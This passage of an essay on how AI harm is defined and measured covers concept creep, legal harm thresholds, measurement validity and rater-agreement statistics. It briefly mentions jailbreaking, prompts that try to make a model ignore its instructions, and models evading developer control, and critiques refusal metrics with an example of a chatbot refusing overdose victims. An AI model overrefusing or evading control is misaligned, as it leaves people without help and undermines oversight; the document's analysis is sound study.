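The York group could answer that it does not want anyone to ignore systemic harm, but assigns it to "ethical AI", a wider field that includes safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably object, since they think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. But their argument is about which research to fund and which experts to consult, and it does not show that an engineer should have to estimate a chatbot's effect on democracy before certifying it as safe. They also acknowledge that in their conception of the field they take for granted which outcomes are harmful and that people can measure them, so MLCommons cannot use that conception to choose its categories.

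A more direct problem for the York proposal is that some systemic harms are easier to test for than distress. An evaluator can test for discrimination by submitting the same job application under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the results. Ghosh and colleagues describe a project to test for gender stereotypes similarly, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the people mentioned. To keep the work manageable, it covers only stereotypes documented in English-speaking American settings. The practical objection to including systemic harms is therefore convincing for the erosion of democracy but much less so for bias, and it seems better to decide case by case which ones to include than to exclude them all.

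### Concept creep

Extending safety to cover distress is an example of "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the tendency of harm-related concepts to expand over time. Concepts creep vertically when people apply them to milder cases, and horizontally when people apply them to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Psychologists later extended the term vertically to unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally to adults at work, shunning and online abuse.

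Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe ones. They start from the safety engineers' definition, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Writers on AI have added systemic injustice and the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. They have also added effects on mood and emotional well-being, whereas engineers traditionally considered only severe psychological damage such as trauma.

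Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good overall. In its favour, risk assessors now consider more of the ways AI can hurt someone, including how different risks interact. Developers writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, also have more reason to state exactly which harms they have considered. But the expansion has contributed to disputes within the field. Some researchers object to including social justice, and others do not want to be associated with movements concerned about human extinction. If everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" may become too vague to use, and companies may find it easier to present general model improvements as progress on safety.

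Some of what they describe may not be creep, because they compare how safety engineers use a word with how AI researchers use it, and they acknowledge that the change of setting explains part of the difference. Human extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since it would be the worst possible harm to human health. They reply that such risks include the loss of human agency and meaning as well as death.

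Broadening the definition of harm makes it harder to compare results over time. Suppose a company records 100 cases of psychological harm in a year when it counts only diagnosed illnesses, and 300 the next year, when it also counts distress. Its chatbot may not have become more harmful. The company could avoid this confusion by continuing to publish the old count alongside the new one. Publishing both would not show that the old threshold was right, because users may have been just as distressed the year before without anyone recording it.

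### Thresholds in law

Legislators have to make similar choices in words that a court can apply. Britain's Online Safety Act defines harm as "physical or psychological". Fearnley and colleagues explain that the Act also makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false, with the intention of causing "non-trivial" harm of either kind and without a reasonable excuse. That threshold rules out mild annoyance, but a court still has to decide when annoyance becomes non-trivial harm.

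The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act would have banned certain manipulative systems that were likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", and both York papers still quote that wording as if it were the law. The Act adopted in 2024 instead bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Its recitals mention physical and psychological health, financial interests, and harm that accumulates over time. A gradual loss like Joan's could therefore qualify in principle, but her sister would have to show that the chatbot's techniques were manipulative or deceptive, that they impaired Joan's ability to make an informed decision, and that the resulting harm was significant.

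The Act also requires some developers to report a "serious incident", which it defines as one that results in a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The part about rights can cover discrimination and sets no minimum number of victims. Joan's lost evenings would probably not count unless her health suffered seriously.

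California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of several specified ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

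People who reject this threshold can still check whether a case meets it, as with a speed limit, although a model's contribution to an attack is harder to establish than the number of victims. The definition achieves this precision by leaving out many harms. An attack that seriously injures exactly 50 people and does little damage to property falls below the threshold. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 separate conversations, the total would be four times the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. Biased hiring, political persuasion and Joan's isolation do not count at all.

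California's legislators may still regard these omitted outcomes as harmful. SB 53 also requires developers to report some smaller incidents, including any death or injury that results from losing control of a model. A separate state law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Narrow lists, broad lists and who should choose

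Narrow lists are easier to verify, and they also produce fewer false alarms. Suppose each check on a list has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless chatbot, and the errors are independent. With $n$ checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If an AI system causes none of the harms on a list, and each harm is tested independently with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 46% for a list of 12 harms and 97% for a list of 66. An evaluator can lower this chance by requiring stronger evidence for each harm, but then she will miss more real ones.

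Narrow lists tend to miss harm that is small for each person but affects many people. If a chatbot causes ten million users to each lose one evening a month with friends, together they lose 120 million evenings a year. Khan and Prithula mention this effect of scale, along with harms that take years to appear or are hard to see. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, raise a related concern about Canada's proposed AI law. It covered economic harm to individuals, but automated trading can also create collective risks, such as destabilising a financial market.

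A broad list of harms makes sense for deciding what to investigate and a narrow one for deciding what to punish, because a mistaken ban can do much more damage than a mistaken investigation, which wastes some time. Harms can move from the broad list to the narrow one as researchers find better ways to measure them.

Who should choose is partly a political question. Fearnley and Habli point out that the boundaries of AI safety affect which research gets funding, whose expertise counts and what governments regulate. Companies have the weakest claim to choose which harms they are judged on, because they can improve their results by shortening the list. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its usage policy. Using a model for military tasks then no longer broke that part of OpenAI's rules, although the possible harm to people in a war had not changed.

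An elected legislature has a better claim to set legal minimums, because voters can remove its members. But a majority may overlook harms that fall mainly on a minority. Experts can say which harms are likely and which a test could detect, but their expertise does not settle how much friendship matters compared with comfort.

The people whom the harms affect have so far had little say in the lists that evaluators use. Ghosh and colleagues concede that the MLCommons group wrote its standard in line with American cultural norms and without a period for public comment. MLCommons later chose Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write test prompts in Hindi with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists. This probably made the prompts more realistic, but Tattle was working within two categories already on the list, hate and sex-related crimes. Consulting lonely users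 of companion chatbots in the same way would help Joan's sister only if those users could also propose new categories, such as the loss of friends.

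## Whether harm tests measure harm

A committee can agree on a category of harm and a threshold and still produce a test that measures something else. AILuminate's rule on medical advice, for example, measures how often a chatbot adds a disclaimer, not how often its advice is dangerous. Political scientists have long had this problem when measuring concepts such as democracy, which nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

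### Four steps from a concept to a score

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, divide measurement into four steps, which they credit to Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*. For Joan's chatbot, the steps might go like this:

1. *Contextualisation.* The evaluators decide what they want to know. Chouldechova's team offers a template: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Here that could be the share (amount) of replies (instances) that discourage contact with friends (concept), among all replies to adult users in March (population).
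2. *Systematisation.* They write an explicit definition. Does a reply discourage contact if it only agrees with a user who has already decided to stay in?
3. *Operationalisation.* They turn the definition into a procedure, with instructions for raters, a plan for sampling conversations and a rule for combining labels.
4. *Application.* They run the procedure and get a number.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that all four parts of the template need this treatment, not only the concept. If the evaluators sample conversations in which testers were trying to make the chatbot misbehave, they will vastly overestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. If each instance is only a single reply, a rater who reads "You deserve a quiet night in" can't tell whether Joan was about to cancel dinner or was recovering from flu.

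Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many AI researchers skip systematisation and go straight from a vague concept to a procedure for measuring it. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. If they disagreed, the scores combine two concepts, and nobody can tell from the scores how much each concept contributes.

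Writing the definition down separately also lets more people argue about it. Joan's sister could object, without reading any code, that a definition ignores cancelled dinners. But an explicit definition can still be a bad one, even if raters would hardly ever disagree about how to apply it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

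### Evidence that a test is valid

No one has a list of correct answers for a concept like emotional reliance, so evaluators have to support a test's validity with indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues describe several kinds, and the table applies five of them to a hypothetical test of whether chatbots foster emotional reliance.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Evidence that would support it |
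|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and whether the procedure follows the definition | Psychologists and lonely users find no major gaps, and an audit finds no errors in the scoring |
| Convergent | Whether results resemble those of other validated tests of the same or a similar concept | Clinicians who read the same conversations rank the chatbots in a similar order |
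| Discriminant | Whether results differ from those of tests of different concepts | Scores do not simply follow how warm the replies are |
| Predictive | Whether results predict related facts outside the test | Users of chatbots that score badly go on to see their friends less |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the test | Developers who train against it do not produce chatbots that coldly turn lonely people away |

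None of these is enough alone. Two tests can agree because they share a mistake, for instance if both teams copied the same flawed definition. Discriminant evidence also needs care, because related concepts should overlap a little. Wallach and colleagues note that text demeaning a social group is often hostile, so a test for demeaning text would also be suspicious if its results were unrelated to those of a hostility test.

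Predictive evidence would be the most useful kind for a test of harm, but its value depends on what the test predicts. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, scores for demeaning text should predict whether the user's prompt mentioned the groups in question. A test could pass that check even if no reply ever affected anybody. Predicting what later happens to users is much harder, and even a correct prediction may not show that the chatbot caused the harm. For example, a chatbot's score might predict loneliness among its users only because lonelier people prefer that chatbot.

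Consequential validity differs from other kinds of validity because it concerns the effects of using a test, which can be harmful even when the test measures its target accurately. If a company builds a filter on an accurate test for demeaning text, the filter might block replies to disabled users who want help writing about insults they have received. The company would then have a reason to change how it uses the test, but not necessarily evidence that the test measures the wrong thing.

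### Erasure

Erasure shows how hard systematisation can be. It is usually classed as a representational harm, one that arises from how a system portrays social groups, and it often consists of omissions from a text. An earlier definition described it as a failure to recognise that a group exists, which gives a rater little to look for.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed definition. Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, distinguishes the words someone says from what they do in saying them, such as asking or threatening, and from the effects that follow. The paper defines erasure as something a text does, namely disempowering a group by treating a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is.

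They list 12 patterns. Six involve treating groups' needs and experiences as equal when they are not, for example by playing down a historical persecution or rejecting accommodations for a minority. The other six involve treating groups as indistinguishable or shutting them out, for example by confusing two nationalities or denying that bisexual people exist. Mentioning a group is not enough to reinforce a hierarchy, even if it brings one to mind, as a question about where local gay people like to meet does.

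To measure this, an evaluator could ask raters to mark which patterns appear in each reply, then count the replies with at least one. The raters would also need to see the user's message, since "Yes, that's right" may be harmless or may agree with a claim that bisexuality isn't real. The evaluator could then do this with a random sample of ordinary conversations.

The result would be a rate of erasing replies, which is also a rate of harm only if every erasing reply does harm. Corvi and colleagues' view implies that it does. They separate a system's behaviour from its effects in the world, but they also hold that an erasing reply entrenches a harmful hierarchy at the moment the system generates it. This seems doubtful, because if nobody reads the reply, or the only reader laughs at it, it is hard to say who is worse off. A defender could answer that hierarchies consist partly of what people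 repeatedly hear, so each repetition adds a little. That is plausible for millions of replies, but it is a claim about their effect on people, which researchers cannot establish by reading the replies. Corvi and colleagues accept this for some other effects. For example, they say researchers would probably have to study human behaviour over time to find out whether a system reduces people's participation in public debate.

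Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that a representational harm is a change in how people think and feel, and that observable behaviour is only evidence of it. They suggest measuring the harm with established psychological questionnaires, such as one for social anxiety. This comes closer to measuring an effect on well-being, though it would miss any loss that people do not feel. Chien and Danks also concede that surveying users after every conversation would annoy them and bias the results, so evaluators will often have to rely on behaviour.

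### What 23 people thought of the definition

A team of linguists and computer scientists at Microsoft developed the definition of erasure. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes six two-hour workshops held in New York with 23 adults to find out whether other people understood erasure in the same way. Thirteen participants were Asian, six white, three Black and one of mixed Asian and white background. Seventeen were between 25 and 34, and about half used AI professionally. The participants described their own experiences of erasure and labelled 40 sample statements before seeing a simplified version of the definition and its 12 patterns.

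The participants largely agreed with the definition, but they disputed several points:

- **Which groups can be erased.** Many labelled "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure, because straight people are not at the bottom of a hierarchy. The definition does not specify which hierarchies count.
- **Whether exclusion is erasure.** They accepted a women-only event as mere exclusion. When the announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces, they called it erasure, because it implied that trans women are not women.
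- **Whether the speaker matters.** Some thought that a statement from a chatbot carries more authority than the same statement from a friend, and that the company should answer for it.

Workshop participants also described kinds of erasure that the 12 patterns miss. One mentioned companies that sell mahjong to white customers as an original creation. Others said that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" let people dismiss someone without listening. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a pattern for failing to credit a group's cultural contributions, and suggest that future tests might score erasure of marginalised groups more severely. They are less sure about the labels, which apply to political positions rather than marginalised groups. The team did not publish a revised definition or build a test from it, so nobody yet knows whether the workshops would make measurements of erasure more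 valid.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Participants came up with examples of only six of the 12 patterns themselves, and accepted the other six after seeing them on a handout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people tended to approve whatever definition they were shown, and advise organisers to ask explicitly what is missing. They also note that the participants leaned liberal. A more conservative group might well have disagreed about straight people, and the definition would not have settled the dispute, because it leaves people to judge which hierarchies are harmful.

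### Labelling the prompt instead of the reply

Many evaluators avoid these difficulties by measuring something easier. A common shortcut is to label prompts as harmful or harmless and assume that harmful prompts lead to harmful conversations. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) tested that assumption by giving about 6,000 prompts, already labelled malicious or benign, to seven fairly small open-weight models. An AI judge then read each prompt with its reply and decided whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked a sample of 1,050 pairs.

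In that sample, the prompt labels matched the judge's labels for whole interactions 62.76% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27. The prompt labels matched the two people's labels even less often, so errors by the judge don't explain the mismatch. Over all 41,944 pairs, agreement was only 50.46%, with a kappa of 0.06.

Most of the mismatches were safe replies to malicious prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but at least 93% of the replies to them were safe. The match was probably better in the checked sample because it contained more harmful replies, 15.5% by the judge's count compared with 3.7% overall. Whether a prompt got a harmful reply also depended heavily on the model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one model, but only 18 got one from all seven.

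These percentages may not hold for other models or datasets. In one source of prompts, "malicious" meant a harmful instruction, while in two others it meant an attempt to make a model ignore its existing instructions. Such an attempt might ask for something harmless, such as a poem, so some of the mismatch comes from mixing two definitions. The main result does not depend on the exact figures, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt and a label on the prompt cannot reflect that.

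Labelling the whole interaction corrects this mistake, but it would not have helped Joan. Her message about skipping dinner would count as benign, and the Friday reply would count as safe because she had no malicious intent for the chatbot to comply with.

### Counting refusals

Another shortcut is to count how often a model refuses. Chouldechova and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that most studies of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) define safety as refusing harmful requests. Researchers increasingly question this definition.

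A refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't measure how a model responds when it should help. Suppose 100 users ask a chatbot for help with a crime and another 100 ask what to do after accidentally taking too much medicine. A chatbot that refuses all 200 scores 100% on the criminal requests. One that refuses 95 of the criminal requests and gives sound advice to everyone who took too much medicine scores 95%. The first chatbot looks safer on this test even though it left 100 people without urgent help.

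Answering can also be the safest response to a worrying message. For instance, OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI to people is not a refusal. Some automated judges only search for particular phrases, so they may count a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then provides the requested instructions.

Refusal works best as a measure when almost any helpful answer would be dangerous, as with a request for a nerve gas recipe. Most of what lonely users write to companion chatbots contains nothing to refuse, so refusal works worst as a measure there.

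### Testing one reply at a time

Most benchmarks use single exchanges, which can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose raters score how strongly each reply discourages contact with friends, from 0 to 10, and the policy forbids anything above 4. One chatbot scores 2 every evening for 90 evenings. Another scores 6 once and 0 on the other 89 evenings. Only the second breaks the policy, but the first seems more likely to change how someone lives. Adding up the scores may not measure the total effect either, since a user might start ignoring mild hints, or might come to trust the chatbot more and give each hint more weight. A test that scores replies separately cannot show which happens.

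Some problems are visible only across many replies. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about a system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples when users had not specified the characters. Any one of these stories would be fine, but one participant said it would be erasure if the system made the same assumption even after 100 prompts. To detect this, an evaluator has to look at many stories and decide what distribution would be acceptable, which is another value judgement.

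Testers can use longer conversations, with volunteers or a language model playing the user, to catch a chatbot that behaves well for ten messages and then becomes possessive. With a simulated user, though, the test still measures only what the chatbot writes, because a simulated user has no friendships for the chatbot to damage. Once studies of real users have shown which patterns of replies lead to harm, evaluators can look for those patterns in tests of output at little expense.

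### How far existing measures are from harm

Few researchers have made that connection. In *Measuring What Matters* (October 2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reviewed 791 measures from 257 computing papers on AI ethics. They tried to place each measure in a chain that runs from a part of the system to one of its attributes, then to a hazard and finally to a harm. In a lending system, for example, the part could be the output, and its attribute the share of applicants approved in each group. A large gap between groups is a hazard, and the harm occurs when people lose out on loans.

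The reviewers sorted the measures by the main type of harm to which they relate:

| Type of harm | Number of measures | An example of what they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal, including loss of privacy, control or well-being | 231 | How often users follow an AI system's suggestions |
| Social system, meaning large-scale effects | 205 | Greenhouse gas emissions |
| Allocative, meaning lost resources or opportunities | 198 | The gap in loan approvals between groups |
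| Representational | 104 | How prominently each group appears in training images |
| Quality of service | 53 | Differences in accuracy between groups |

None of the examples in the last column is itself a harm to a person. Following a suggestion, for instance, may be wise or foolish. Of the 791 measures, 453 assess the model, 337 assess its output, and 201 assess how users interact with the output (some assess more than one). None of the 201 is a measure of representational harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced.

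Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set the threshold. Most of the criteria concerned fairness, such as the rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Without a criterion, an evaluator can report that a score rose from 0.2 to 0.3 but not whether the increase is cause for concern.

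The review's database search ended with papers from August 2023, and the review covers academic work, not companies' own tests. The reviewers also relied on each paper's framing to decide which harm a measure related to. The measures can still be useful, but because they haven't been linked to users' experience, a better score is not yet evidence that fewer people are harmed.

### What a test result can support

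OpenAI reported a 3% violation rate on emotional reliance for its updated GPT-5. A reader might draw several conclusions from this figure, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's judges marked 3% of the responses in this test as violations | The records of the test |
| About 3% of responses in ordinary use are violations | A random sample of ordinary conversations, and evidence that the judges apply the policy correctly |
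| This model fosters less emotional reliance than a rival | The same prompts and scoring for both, and evidence that the policy captures emotional reliance |
| This model harms 3% of its users | A definition of harm, a baseline, and evidence of what happened to the users |

Even the first claim should state the conditions, including how many times the testers tried each prompt. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 50 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Two teams could therefore correctly report 1% and 39% for the same model and prompt.

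Estimating how many people a chatbot's replies harm requires knowing at least how many recipients have the bad outcome and how many would have had it anyway. Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users, 3% of them, or 30,000, receive a reply that discourages them from seeing friends, and harm means losing at least half of one's contact with friends because of such a reply. If 10% of those 30,000 lose that much contact and 8% would have lost it anyway, the replies account for a net increase of 600 people. If 10% would have lost it anyway, the net increase would be zero, although the chatbot's violation rate would be the same.

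## How far raters agree

A violation rate can depend on who labels the replies. If two people label the same 100 replies from Joan's chatbot and disagree about 40 of them, the company could get a very different rate by changing its raters. Evaluators therefore often give some replies to several raters and report how well the labels match. Several statistics measure this, and the choice of statistic can make the same labels seem much more or less consistent.

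### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. For yes-or-no labels on $N$ replies, it is

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

where $a$ is the number of replies both raters call harmful and $d$ is the number both call safe.

Raw agreement can be high even if nobody reads the replies. Two raters who each mark 6% of replies harmful at random will agree about 89% of the time, because both call nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, subtracts the agreement that the raters' overall labelling rates would produce by chance:

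$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of replies that raters A and B call harmful. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

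$D_o$ is the disagreement between labels given to the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 1 and 2.

Suppose two raters label 100 replies from ordinary use, where harm is rare, and 100 replies to difficult prompts, where it is common.

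| | Ordinary replies | Replies to difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 2 | 46 |
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Only rater A says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says harmful | 4 | 4 |

The raters agree on 92 replies in each set. In the ordinary set, each rater marks 6 replies harmful, so

$$P_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 \approx 0.887, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.92-0.887}{1-0.887} \approx 0.29$$

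In the difficult set, each rater marks 50 replies harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 divided by 0.5, or 0.84. Alpha equals kappa to two decimal places in both sets.

### Why rare harms lower kappa

When harm is rare, raters would agree on most replies by chance, so a few disputed replies can lower kappa a great deal. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, a 2023 paper on posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme example in which one of 100 posts is hate speech and only one of the two raters finds it. They agree on 99% of the posts, but kappa is 0.

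Kappa is also unstable when there are few harmful replies. If one rater in the ordinary set changed her rating of a single disputed reply to harmful, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. The same change in the difficult set would raise it only from 0.84 to 0.86.

Statisticians have proposed other measures partly for this reason. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 however common harm is, which gives $2P_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but calculates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of replies that the raters call harmful. As harm gets rarer, chance agreement falls in AC1 but rises in kappa. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses, and is identical to AC1 for yes-or-no labels.

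| | Ordinary replies | Replies to difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AC1 or AC2 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| When one rater says harmful, how often the other does too | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| When one rater says safe, how often the other does too | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Agreement on the ordinary set looks much better when measured by PABAK or AC1, but when one rater calls a reply harmful, the other still agrees only a third of the time. That is a problem for anyone who relies on these raters to find harmful replies, and they could not detect it from the AC1 of 0.91 alone. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how reliably people can assess streets from photographs, recommends reporting PABAK as well as kappa because PABAK ignores differences in how common each feature is. Publishing the four counts is better still, since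 readers can then calculate whichever statistic they want.

Another defect of kappa is that it can be higher for a lenient rater and a strict one than for two raters with similar standards, even when both pairs agree equally often. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares pairs of raters who agree on 60 of 100 cases. If one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. If they say yes to 60 and 30, it is 0.26.

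### What counts as good agreement

Many papers translate these numbers into words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands are conventions, and other researchers use different cutoffs. For example, an alpha of 0.63 falls in the "substantial" band, but Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

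The band a result falls in also depends on the statistic. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives the example of two clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, whose agreement is "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call it inappropriate to apply the bands to AC1. They add that researchers can compare kappas from different studies only in broad terms, and that the same level of agreement may be enough for one purpose but not another. A company might accept a kappa of 0.5 for choosing which conversations to review, but a regulator should require a higher one before fining anyone.

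### Agreement about prompts and about replies

Raters can agree fairly well about which requests are dangerous, but much less about which replies do harm. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how language models respond to questions about disability, using 175 prompts in 12 categories of harm and collecting 525 replies from three models. One prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg without seeing it, and a bad answer tells the user to touch the hot pan. The four raters had personal experience of disability, including limited mobility and low vision.

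All four raters scored every prompt for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.63. They ranked the 12 categories in almost the same order (the rank correlation was 0.99), but differed widely on how harmful the prompts were, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4.

Two of the four then labelled each reply harmful or safe. They agreed on 73% of the replies, with an average kappa of 0.31. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping, and least on pity, which includes treating disabled people as tragic or inspiring (kappa 0.09), and erasure, which here means ignoring a disability when it is relevant (0.18). These last two figures are rough, since each comes from only about 30 replies. The raters had given the erasure prompts some of the highest scores for harmfulness, averaging 4.55 out of 5, but they agreed little on which replies to those prompts were harmful.

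The disagreement had a large effect on the harm rate. Among the 382 replies on which both raters agreed, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater settled the other 143, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if Kim and colleagues had counted every disputed reply as safe, and 40% if they had counted every one as harmful.

The fifth rater was an expert in testing AI systems but had no personal experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category, so a different fifth rater might well have produced a higher rate. The three models ranked in the same order before and after this step, with Llama 4 Maverick worst and Phi-4 best, so the test is more trustworthy for comparing them than for estimating how often any of them gives a harmful reply.

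### Clear cases, borderline cases and near misses

Agreement also depends heavily on which items the raters see. *HateCheck* (2020), a test for software that detects hate speech, started with 3,901 short examples that were meant to be clear. Five trained raters labelled each one, with a kappa of 0.93. The researchers then dropped the few unclear examples, along with others built from the same templates.

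Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, instead chose prompts to which an automated classifier gave a probability of harm between 35% and 65%, such as a request for a comedy sketch about refugees. Six university students labelled the prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful. Both kappas measure agreement on the items tested, not agreement about harm in general, so a company could raise its kappa by filling its test with obvious cases.

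Raters can agree more about one model's replies than another's, even when the prompts are identical. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave eight models, all of which accept both text and images, the same 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Raters gave the replies 82,256 scores, from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). The table gives the results for four of the models.

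| Model | Scores of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Raters agreed much more about Claude Sonnet 4.5 than about Pixtral 12B when agreement was measured with AC2, but much less when it was measured with alpha. The rarity of harmful replies cannot fully explain Claude's low alpha, because GPT-4o had the same share of "not at all harmful" scores and an alpha of 0.94. Ford and colleagues found that raters who disagreed about Claude and GPT-5 were usually only one step apart, and AC2 counts a one-step difference as mostly agreement.

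But a one-step disagreement, which AC2 treats as slight, can decide whether a reply counts as a successful attack. The study's attack success rate counts every score above "not at all harmful" as a success. GPT-5's rate was 27%, and just over half of that came from scores of "mildly harmful", which the instructions define as having a "minor, negligible impact".

### Experts disagree too

Experts also disagree with each other, although companies sometimes hire them in the hope that they will agree where other people do not. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, which the company calls "fair" reliability.

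These percentages measure raw agreement, so the same percentage can correspond to very different kappas. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies. If each calls half of the replies undesirable, kappa is 0.48, but if each calls only 15% undesirable, it is about zero. The disability study had similar raw agreement, 73%, and an average kappa of 0.31.

Other clinicians have agreed much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. For how clearly a reply set out the chatbot's limits, alpha was −0.20, which means agreement was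 lower than chance would produce. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 on this quality, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. This psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4.

The best result comes from Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the researchers gave them feedback between batches.

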